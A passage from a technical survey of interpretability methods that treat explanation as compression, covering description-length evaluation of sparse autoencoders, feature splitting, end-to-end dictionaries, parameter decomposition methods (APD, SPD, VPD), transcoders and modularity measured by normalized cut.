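To find which dictionary gives the lowest bit count, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They varied the dictionary size and the number of active entries, and compared settings with the same mean squared error on test images (0.0150). Rounding each active value to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001, so they counted values at that precision. They then computed the entropy of each entry's rounded values, which is the average number of bits an ideal code needs per value, and summed the entropies across entries.

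Narrow dictionaries with many active entries gave long descriptions because many values had to be sent. Their entries looked like small spots or fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very wide dictionaries also gave long descriptions because identifying the active entries took more bits. Their entries looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. The paper shows this minimum on a graph but doesn't give the dictionary size as a number. It seemed to be near the size at which entries that never activate start to accumulate, but this wasn't tested systematically.

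This result is encouraging but small. The autoencoders described images, where anyone can recognize a pen stroke, rather than a network's activations. The answer may also depend on the tolerance. A commenter asked whether one autoencoder might be better at a low bit rate and another at a high one. One of the researchers expected something like this if every code had a fixed rate, but they hadn't tested it. A researcher who uses the method has to choose the tolerance and then train a set of autoencoders to find the minimum.

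### Feature splitting

When researchers make a dictionary larger, a single entry often splits into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* separates useful splits from wasteful ones, with examples from Trenton Bricken's team at Anthropic. Readers learn something new when an entry for mathematical terminology splits into entries for quantifiers, category theory and so on, but not from dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts.

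A toy model shows how the bit count could limit the wasteful kind. Suppose two features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. The dictionary can have one entry for each and use both when both are present. Or it can have three entries that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The second dictionary always has a lower $L_0$. Sending whether an entry with probability $p$ is active takes on average

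$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, and the totals come out as follows.

| Dictionary | Average number of active entries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A and B as separate entries | 0.200 | 0.938 |
| Three entries, A and B independent | 0.190 | 0.954 |
| Three entries, correlation of 0.5 between A and B | 0.145 | 0.837 |

If the features are independent, splitting makes the code sparser but longer, so a dictionary chosen to minimize bits would not split them. If they often occur together, it would include an entry for the combination. With these probabilities, the two dictionaries need the same number of bits when the correlation is about 0.16.

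Maximizing sparsity and minimizing description length can also lead to different codes for hierarchical features. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary autoencoder can minimize $L_0$ with separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", which take 1.62 bits on average. A tree-shaped code first records whether an animal is mentioned and, only if so, whether it is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits on average, although the average number of active entries rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The autoencoder can use this shorter code only if the tree is built into it.

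Counting bits could also help choose between explanations with equal sparsity and equal error. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* points out that the same dictionary can explain the same activations in different ways that tie on both measures. For example, if a network represents each object as a color plus a shape, a red square and a blue circle add up to the same activations as a red circle and a blue square. A dictionary with an entry for each kind of object can reconstruct these activations perfectly with either pair. A code that gives common entries shorter names would use fewer bits for the more common pair.

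### Tests and extensions since 2024

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) challenge the bit count most directly in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. They use the same sender and receiver setup, measure the message's length by the number of active entries, and study how shortening the message affects what the entries mean.

A dictionary with room for only two entries can't give three concepts, such as wings, beaks and wheels, an entry each. It could have entries for wings and wheels and ignore beaks, or it could replace the "wings" entry with a mixed entry for wings plus beaks. In one mathematical model, the mixed entry gives a lower error whenever wings occur more often with a beak than without one. The best dictionary then doesn't have one concept per entry, and a dictionary that does has more error or more active entries. Small autoencoders showed the same tradeoff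 in experiments with 20 artificial concepts. The proof of how large these increases are relies on simplifications, such as concepts at right angles to each other, so the amounts may not carry over to language models.

Mencattini and colleagues also checked nine existing measures of dictionary quality, using published autoencoders for the language model Gemma. If one autoencoder has both fewer active entries and a lower error than another, their theory predicts that its entries are more mixed. Automated labeling, in which a language model describes the entries, gave the opposite ranking in 89% of such pairs among the TopK autoencoders. They take this as evidence against the labels. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because their theorem is about the best possible autoencoder at each level of sparsity and error. A real autoencoder that trained badly can have more active entries, a higher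 error and more mixed entries than another.

By contrast, description length gives good results in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which compares ordinary dictionaries with ones whose entries come in blocks that switch on together. Blocks suit features that need more than one number, such as a position on a curve. Naming a block also takes fewer bits than naming each of its entries. If we group the 16,384 entries from the earlier example into blocks of four, naming five active blocks takes about 53 bits, while naming 20 separate entries takes 219. On activations from the image model DINOv3, with the error held fixed, block dictionaries needed fewer bits than ordinary ones at every size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four entries gave the shortest descriptions. The drawback is that a reader has to interpret the entries in a block together.

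### What later layers read

All of these codes describe the activations but don't account for how the rest of the network uses them. Suppose the activations at some point are (3, 100) and every later layer uses only the first number. Dropping the first number adds 9 to the squared error and dropping the second adds 10,000, so an autoencoder that can keep only one will keep the second, even though it has no effect on the network's output.

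*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows the mismatch by writing both networks as compression problems. The original network has to keep the error in its final output small, while the autoencoder has to keep the error in the activations small, so the best features for one may not be the best for the other.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post by researchers at Apollo Research, builds a wider objection on this. Activations inherit patterns from the data, including patterns the network never uses. Suppose a network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. A dictionary with one entry for each combination needs one active entry at a time, while a dictionary of two colors and two shapes needs two. Each dictionary has four entries, so naming an entry takes two bits, and the first dictionary describes an activation in two bits while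 the second takes four. But later layers may well read color and shape separately. In other cases the separate features are sparser, but the Apollo researchers say this doesn't help, because the network doesn't necessarily use the sparser version.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had already tried a remedy. They put the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ back into the language model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder to keep the final predictions the same. The loss is

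$$\text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i z_i,$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the model's original and changed predictions, KL measures how far apart they are, and $\phi$ plays the part of $\lambda$. The language model itself stays fixed.

They compared three autoencoders on the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, chosen because the three harmed the model's predictions by similar amounts. The last column applies the bit formula to their results, with 8 bits per value.

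| Trained to match | Active entries | Entries in use | Increase in prediction loss | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 1,573 |
| Final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 617 |
| Final predictions and activations at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 805 |

More than half of the ordinary code described details that had little effect on the predictions. The entries in the end-to-end dictionaries were also less similar to one another, which suggests less feature splitting.

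But the autoencoder with the shortest code in the table changed the activations in later layers much more than the ordinary one did, so the model may have been reaching the same predictions by a different route. Its entries also varied a lot between training runs. Like the one-line program for modular addition, it gives a short description with the right outputs that may not be mechanistically faithful. Braun and colleagues added the third version to address this. It uses some extra bits, but it keeps later activations about as close to the original as the ordinary autoencoder does and gives similar entries from run to run. Its entries scored at least as high for interpretability under automated labeling as the ordinary autoencoder's. Both end-to-end versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary one.

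Karvonen got most of the benefit with less compute by training autoencoders on activations as usual and matching the model's predictions only for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss and, on Gemma-2-2B, matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels. Even a small, rank-two change to the autoencoder captured more than half of the gain, which suggests that ordinary dictionaries had mostly found useful directions and shared one easily corrected error. That would be a less serious problem than the one Apollo diagnosed. But lower prediction loss didn't reliably make the dictionaries better on practical benchmarks, where some scores rose and others fell.

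Several commenters on the Apollo post defended ordinary dictionaries. One argued that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected, which would expose patterns that the network ignores. Another thought it would be a great achievement to know which concepts a network represents, even if the network divides them up differently from the dictionary. The Apollo researchers replied that the raw neurons also contain all of the network's features, divided up differently, and that the entire task is to find the right division.

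This seems right for explaining the computation, but too strict for only finding out what information is there. The Apollo researchers also doubted that either end-to-end dictionaries or transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input) would solve the whole problem in their current form. A layer that only rotates its input passes along every pattern in the data, used or unused, so a transcoder trained on that layer would learn even the unused ones. By then, their group was trying to break up the weights directly.

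## Short descriptions of a network's parameters

The Apollo researchers turned to the parameters because these produce the activations. Everything a network learns in training is stored in its parameters, which together form a single vector in a space with one dimension per parameter. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed looking for the network's mechanisms as vectors in this space that add up to the full parameter vector. They call these vectors parameter components.

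Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. This may involve many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector in parameter space holds the fact. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and on no others, so someone studying any other input can ignore the vector.

Braun and colleagues used the minimum description length principle to set three requirements for splitting a network's parameters into components. The components must add up to the original parameters, as few of them as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few independent directions within a layer. Braun and colleagues reject a neuron-by-neuron description, which also adds up to the original parameters, because it is longer than necessary and many of its parts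 are polysemantic.

In this version of the message, Alice tells Bob which components the network needs for one input and sends him those components. The others add nothing to the message's length, so the message for a single input can be short even if the full set of components contains more numbers than the network has parameters.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

The 2025 method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), uses gradient descent to train a fixed number of components $P_c$, each with as many parameters as the network. One loss is the squared difference between their sum and the original parameters. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then adds up only the $k$ components with the largest estimates, runs the network with those parameters, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the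 original network's output.

The last loss keeps the components simple. The natural measure of simplicity is the rank of each weight matrix, the number of independent input directions that affect its output. Rank changes in jumps, so APD instead penalizes $\sum_m \lambda_m^p$, where the $\lambda_m$ are the matrix's singular values and $p$ is below 1. With $p = 0.5$, the penalty is about 1.4 for a matrix with a single singular value of 2 and 2 for a matrix with two singular values of 1.

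Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One of these, from Elhage and colleagues, represents five features in two dimensions. Its weights form a table with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. When only the third feature is present, the network multiplies the other four columns by zero, so it needs only the third. The expected mechanisms are therefore five tables, each with one of the original columns and zeros everywhere else. The singular value decomposition can't find them, because it splits a table with two rows into at most two pieces. APD found all five. Their columns pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but were about 11% too short.

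Another network had to compute $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. It learned to spread each function over several neurons, which worked better than giving 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignoring the rest. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, though some components also computed part of a second function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random, the error rose a lot if that half included the components for the inputs that were present, and only slightly otherwise. APD also worked on a version with the 50 neurons divided between two layers. It found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

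APD was too computationally demanding for much larger networks. Splitting a network of 28 million parameters into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. APD also gave the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, users had to choose $k$ beforehand, which required knowing roughly how many mechanisms the network uses at a time. Gradients can also be a poor guide to the effect of actually removing a component.

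### Removing parts at random

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) addresses all of these problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the network-sized components with much smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one, so it reads one direction $V_c$ and writes another, $U_c$:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

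A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents takes only 3,840 numbers to describe. Panickssery's proposal used similar pieces from the singular value decomposition. Unlike that decomposition, SPD can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate features that overlap. Researchers can later group subcomponents from several matrices into one full component.

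SPD also tests importance by ablation instead of estimating it from gradients. For each input, a small trained network gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that one can remove any amount of the subcomponent without changing the output, and an importance of 1 means that one can't remove any. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

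$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $g = 1$, the mask is always 1. If $g = 0$, it can be anything from 0 to 1, and if $g = 0.6$ and $r = 0.5$, it is 0.8.

The network then runs with the masked subcomponents, and a loss penalizes differences between its output and the original network's. This loss alone would be lowest if every subcomponent had an importance of 1, so a second loss penalizes high importances. A third repeats the output comparison with only one layer masked at a time, and a fourth keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The method does not require choosing $k$.

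On the network with five features, SPD found columns with the right directions and almost the right length (a ratio of 0.993 to the true length, compared with 0.893 for APD). Bushnaq and colleagues also tested SPD on a harder version of this network, with an extra matrix in the middle that passes its two inputs on unchanged. A dictionary trained on the activations there could keep splitting features. SPD found two subcomponents for the extra matrix and five for the features, and shrank the rest to almost nothing. APD failed on this network. SPD also succeeded on a network with 102 functions spread over 51 neurons in three layers, where APD had failed.

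APD and SPD gave different results on the toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. APD divided the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD divided it into 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active whatever the input, which makes them in effect one large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's result is correct and that APD's came from a bad choice of $k$. They cite SPD's closer match to the original computation, but admit that they hadn't known beforehand which answer to expect. The toy model therefore couldn't serve as an independent test for that matrix, because the answer came from SPD itself.

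*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapts SPD to transformers. The original importance function uses only one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same importance, even though the second probably matters more for what follows. Christensen and Smith let the function use other positions too. They tested it on a two-layer transformer trained to find a special token earlier in a sequence and repeat the token after it, which requires an induction head. Five of the six attention matrices decomposed needed one subcomponent each. The sixth needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

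Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two subcomponents in the first MLP layer made the model much less likely to name the right sport and had little effect on other facts. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Because two sentences leave most of the network unused, a decomposition can form a new, smaller circuit from the spare subcomponents. They tried to prevent this by replacing only a random selection of layers at a time.

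### Removing the worst possible combination

Random masks can miss serious faults. Suppose that 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and that 50 of them each add 1 to an output while the other 50 each subtract 1, so they cancel. Random masks leave an error of about 3, because the remaining contributions mostly cancel too. But keeping all the positive subcomponents and removing all the negative ones gives an error of 50.

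When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained decompositions of larger models with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the output worse than random, even though these masks removed only parts that the decomposition marked as unnecessary. Their new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the values of $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible.

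To write out VPD's losses, let $y_b$ be the original model's predictions on text $b$, and $y_b(r)$ its predictions with masked weights. A batch has $B$ texts of $T$ tokens, and $N$ is the number of parameters. For each subcomponent $c$, let $s_c$ be the sum of $g^p$ over all $BT$ positions. For small $p$, this is close to the number of positions where the subcomponent has any importance. The remainder $\Delta$ is the original weights minus the sum of the subcomponents, and its importance is always 0.

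| Loss | Formula | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | $\max_r \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \text{KL}(y_b, y_b(r))$ | 0.5 | Same output under the worst masks |
| Stochastic reconstruction | $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \text{KL}(y_b, y_b(r))$ with random $r$ | 0.5 | Same output under typical masks |
| Importance minimality | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c$ | 0.0002 | Few subcomponents per position |
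| Frequency minimality | $\frac{1}{BT}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$ | 0.0001 | One job per subcomponent |
| Size of the remainder | $\frac{1}{N}\sum \Delta_{ij}^2$ | 10,000,000 | Subcomponents that add up to the weights |

VPD minimizes the weighted sum of the five terms. The exponent $p$ starts at 2, which is easier to optimize, and falls to 0.4 during training.

Frequency minimality is new in VPD. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a rank-one matrix, so such a matrix is not always simple. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the number they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Suppose such a subcomponent is important at eight positions, four for each job. Splitting it in two leaves importance minimality unchanged, since 4 + 4 = 8. But the sum in the frequency loss falls from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2 \times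 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$, which favors the split.

They chose this formula mostly by trial and error, but they also give an argument from description length. An error in a subcomponent does more damage if the network uses that subcomponent often. Keeping the total damage below a fixed limit therefore requires storing frequently used subcomponents more precisely, and the extra bits needed for each one grow with the logarithm of how often the network uses it.

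### Why every combination matters

Bushnaq and colleagues show by counterexample that it is not enough to remove all the unnecessary parts at once and check that the output stays the same. For every input $x$ in a dataset, they invent a component $\theta_x$ that makes the network produce the right output on $x$, and give it an importance of 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. They then add a last component equal to the original parameters minus all the invented ones, with an importance of 0 everywhere.

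This decomposition is a lookup table. It adds up to the original parameters, uses only one component per input and reproduces every output perfectly, but one can build it without knowing anything about how the original network works, and it gives no information about new inputs. It resembles the autoencoder with a dictionary entry for every activation.

The lookup table fails if unnecessary components can be removed in any combination. On input $x$, the components for all other inputs have an importance of 0, so their masks can take any value. Leaving a few of them in place adds parameters unrelated to $x$ and makes the output wrong. Braun and colleagues had argued that APD couldn't keep adding specialized components, because the components have to sum to the original parameters. The counterexample shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself, since a leftover component can always make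 up the difference.

The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If the components in set $S_1$ explain the output on $x_1$ and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$, a network built from both sets gives approximately the right output on both inputs. This is because, under the rule, adding the other set's components barely changes the output on either input. In principle, researchers could then merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of how the model closes brackets or handles pronouns, and eventually of the whole model.

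The rule is too strict if taken literally, though. A network with many features in superposition has a little interference from all the mechanisms it isn't using, like the 100 subcomponents that cancel. An adversary that could choose new masks for each input would make this interference add up, and even a good decomposition would fail. When they evaluate a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of $r$ for every text in the batch, so that it has to find faults that affect many inputs. Training uses a version that needs less compute, which keeps its values of $r$ from one batch to the next and improves them a little each time.

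### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that translate between tokens and activations. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed were in use at the end, and an average of 205 are needed at each token position.

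VPD doesn't do much to compress the network as a whole, but its description of one position is much shorter. The matrix sizes imply that all 38,912 subcomponents take about 121 million numbers to specify, over four times as many as the parameters they describe. Even the 10,000 in use take between 15 and 38 million. The 205 subcomponents used at one position take at most 790,000 numbers, under 3% of the original parameter count. If Bob already has the 10,000, Alice needs only about 2,700 bits to tell him which 205 to use.

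A reader also has to know which mechanisms to name. VPD predicts them with an importance function, an eight-layer transformer whose reported dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the whole language model. A reader who only wants an explanation of one sentence doesn't need this function once someone has listed the mechanisms for that sentence. But predicting which mechanisms the model will use on a new sentence requires either running the function or searching again.

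To see how much the decomposition captures, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with different masks, always leaving out the remainder $\Delta$, and measured its prediction loss. They also report the share of training compute recovered, which is the fraction of the original model's training compute it took to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
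| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second column makes the decomposition look better than the third does, because late in training a model needs a lot of compute for a small improvement. The row for importance above 0 matters most for a short description, since it keeps only the roughly 205 subcomponents in the description. The model then predicts about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Keeping all the other subcomponents too lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, so they are not all unnecessary.

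Few other researchers report compute recovered. Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries that recovered 10% when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's 8–27% covers every layer, but of a far smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

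The adversary does much more damage than random masks. After 20 steps of optimization, the masked model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83, and the text it generates still makes some sense. The divergence is 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would diverge by less than 11. So some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents strongly affect the model's predictions.

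Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is enough. They suggest asking which ablations people will actually perform and making sure the decomposition is unlikely to fail on those. This is a sensible standard for someone who wants to edit a few subcomponents, but it is less useful to someone who wants a guarantee about the model's behavior, because a guarantee has to cover the unlikely cases too.

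### Grouping parts by when the model uses them

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues also group them by description length. If component $i$ consists of $r_i$ subcomponents and is important at $s_i$ positions, a division into $k$ components costs

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active components. The second is how much of the network a reader has to inspect, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily each piece counts. Larger groups shorten the list of active components, but the reader sometimes has to inspect pieces that the input doesn't need.

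Panickssery did not specify how many extra bits a separate part is worth, and $\alpha$ is one way to set this number. Suppose a decomposition has 10,000 components, and the model uses two of its subcomponents equally often. With $\alpha = 1$, joining them shortens the description if, when the model uses one, it also uses the other more than about 13% of the time. With $\alpha = 10$, the threshold is about 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents already made sense alone.

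In this scheme, a part is something the model doesn't need on most inputs. Simon's definition of a module instead requires weak interactions with the rest of the system. Two subcomponents that interact strongly when both are active still count as separate parts if the model often uses one without the other.

VPD therefore has trouble with mechanisms that are always active. A commenter raised this under *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, and one of the researchers replied that VPD can find a mechanism the model uses almost everywhere. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the model's second layer direct attention to the previous token, and they are important at 97% and nearly 100% of positions, respectively. They span several attention heads, which a head-by-head analysis would have missed. But the researcher agreed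 that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring how much the prediction loss rose. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, the loss rose less with VPD at every level of sparsity. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, per layer or by the number of parameters involved. VPD's parts were about as interpretable as the transcoders', and giving VPD up to eight times as many subcomponents didn't lead to feature splitting.

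VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which gives it an advantage over transcoders in a test of those predictions. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on them too. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

VPD was more stable than the transcoders, though. Some of the transcoders were trained on clean inputs from the original model, and the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one instead received the slightly wrong outputs of the transcoders before it. Transcoders trained with those errors present did badly on clean inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. VPD's results hardly changed between the two conditions.

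This is a good reason to doubt the transcoders, but it doesn't settle which method is better. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, VPD masks a random selection of matrices at every training step, so it was trained under something like both conditions. They didn't test a transcoder trained on a mixture of the two. For now, the case for VPD rests on robustness, since its descriptions are no shorter than a transcoder's for the same loss when both have the same objective.

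### Following a pronoun through the model

After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicts "her" when an adversary masks the rest. The set they found contains 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each one influences the others, and drew a graph of these influences.

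Two routes most strongly influence the prediction of "her". In one, subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the subject's gender to the position of "lost". Removing the subcomponent that writes this information there changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other route starts at "lost", where subcomponents in the third MLP layer detect a verb and raise the probability of a pronoun.

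Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the search without an adversary, removing everything outside the set. Six subcomponents were then enough, and they gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the original model. These subcomponents lie almost exactly along the two routes, and they also work for "The lady lost her crown".

This explanation is short and readable and gives the right output, but it isn't mechanistically faithful. When an adversary partly restored the parts of the model it leaves out as unnecessary, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word but don't suppress the parts of the model that favor other words, and the full model has to do both. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, since those methods don't use an adversary.

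The larger graph isn't complete either. Under the adversary's masks, its 150 subcomponents give "her" a probability of 0.443, well below the original. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a small part of it by hand. They found a graph of similar size for "The prince lost his crown", with 95 of the same subcomponents in the same positions. When they ran the princess sentence with just the six subcomponents that suffice for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests the model defaults to male pronouns unless something marks the subject as female.

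### Editing an emoticon by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face such as ":o". Most colons don't begin an emoticon, so the edit couldn't just put "o" after every colon. But several subcomponents in the third MLP layer are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else.

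They took one of these, with read direction $V$ and write direction $U$, and replaced what it writes with the direction $u_o$ that makes the model predict "o":

$$W' = W - \left(U + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right)V^{\top}.$$

Subtracting $UV^{\top}$ removes the old subcomponent, and the rest adds the new one at strength $\alpha$. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent reads a negative number from an emoticon. The edit worked without any training examples.

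For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues used LoRA, a standard method, to train small corrections to the same matrix. Compared with the edit, a correction trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on the rest of the data. One trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. They admit that they picked emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them. So the experiment supports their reading of one subcomponent, but doesn't show that most behaviors are this easy to isolate.

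### What should be short

VPD looks for short descriptions of the parameters that matter on each input, but Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that this is quite the right target. They want a short description of the computation, the steps that turn an input into an output. They write that the description length of the parameters in use "is merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation.

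Description length can fail as a proxy for ease of understanding because subcomponents can interact inside neurons. Suppose that two subcomponents feed the same ReLU neuron, one contributing 3 and the other −2. The neuron outputs 1. It would output 3 with only the first and 0 with only the second, so one can't understand them separately and add up the results. Naming 20 subcomponents takes the same number of bits whether they all feed one neuron or no two feed the same one, but the second case is far easier to understand.

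Rank has a similar weakness, which Braun and colleagues had already noticed in APD. If one network carries out a computation in a single layer and another spreads essentially the same computation over two, the second can have a higher total rank, and so a longer description, even though its steps are no harder to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they regard the rank limit and the frequency loss as stand-ins that worked well enough.

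The graph for "princess" has the same gap. Its arrows show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another in that sentence, but calculating the model's output would also require the rule by which each subcomponent responds to the others, including what the neurons do to their summed inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have started to study these rules. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the subcomponents interacted more simply than in the worst case, possibly because it would be hard to remove so many of them safely if they all depended on one another.

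## Separable modules: finding them and training for them

Unlike description length, modularity as a target takes into account how much the parts of an explanation interact, because the goal is parts that a person can study one at a time.

Modules that work together still have to exchange information, and *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that researchers should concentrate on decoding these exchanges. Its example is a customer who orders sculptures from an artist. Each message has to pick out one of the sculptures the artist can make, and the artist has to read the same message the same way every time. If there are too many sculptures to number, the customer will describe them by their parts, such as the number of figures and the height of each. All the messages then follow one format, so someone who works out the format can read them all.

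The saving could be large. If a message has ten fields with eight options each, there are about a billion possible messages but only 80 entries to learn. The post compares this to reading programs in an unfamiliar language, where most of the work is learning the language once. It also predicts that interfaces will be good places to edit a network, because editing a channel that only carries messages should have few side effects.

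This argument assumes that the network has modules. Even if it does, the post expects many of the network's learned rules of thumb to read its model of the world in their own ways, so there may be many formats to learn. One commenter, who had spent five years reading MySQL's source code, doubted that working software needs clear boundaries at all, and cited a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query. Someone else replied that the function is modular in a looser sense, because its comments divide it into five phases and each condition uses only a few variables, but admitted that nobody has a good definition of this looser sense. Researchers need something they can measure to find out whether a trained network has modules.

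### Clustering the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, borrowed a measure from graph theory. They treated each neuron as a node and linked neurons in adjacent layers, with the absolute value of the weight as the strength of the link. They then scored a division of the neurons into clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

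$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave cluster $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its neurons' degrees, where a neuron's degree is the total strength of its links. Each term is the share of a cluster's connections that lead outside it, so a low n-cut means a modular network. In the example used earlier for $Q$, two triangles joined by a single link, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Moving the node at one end of that link into the other triangle's cluster raises the n-cut to 0.7.

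Nobody knows a fast way to find the division with the lowest n-cut in a large network. Spectral clustering finds a good one in four steps:

1. Put the link strengths in a table $A$ and the neurons' degrees on the diagonal of a table $D$, and compute the normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D - A)$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this table with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and strongly connected neurons tend to get similar numbers.
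3. Use a neuron's $k$ numbers as coordinates, so that each neuron becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space.
4. Group nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

For the two triangles and $k = 2$, one eigenvector gives every node the same number. The other gives 1, 1 and 0.59 to the nodes of one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.59 to the nodes of the other, with ±0.59 at the two ends of the bridge. K-means then puts each triangle in its own cluster.

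Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters. If connections were spread evenly over 12 equal clusters, eleven-twelfths of each cluster's connections would lead outside it, so the n-cut would be 11. Their small image classifiers had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 before training and usually lower ones afterwards. But a few large weights can lower the n-cut wherever they are, so Filan and colleagues shuffled each trained network's weights within each layer 50 times and checked whether the network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions.

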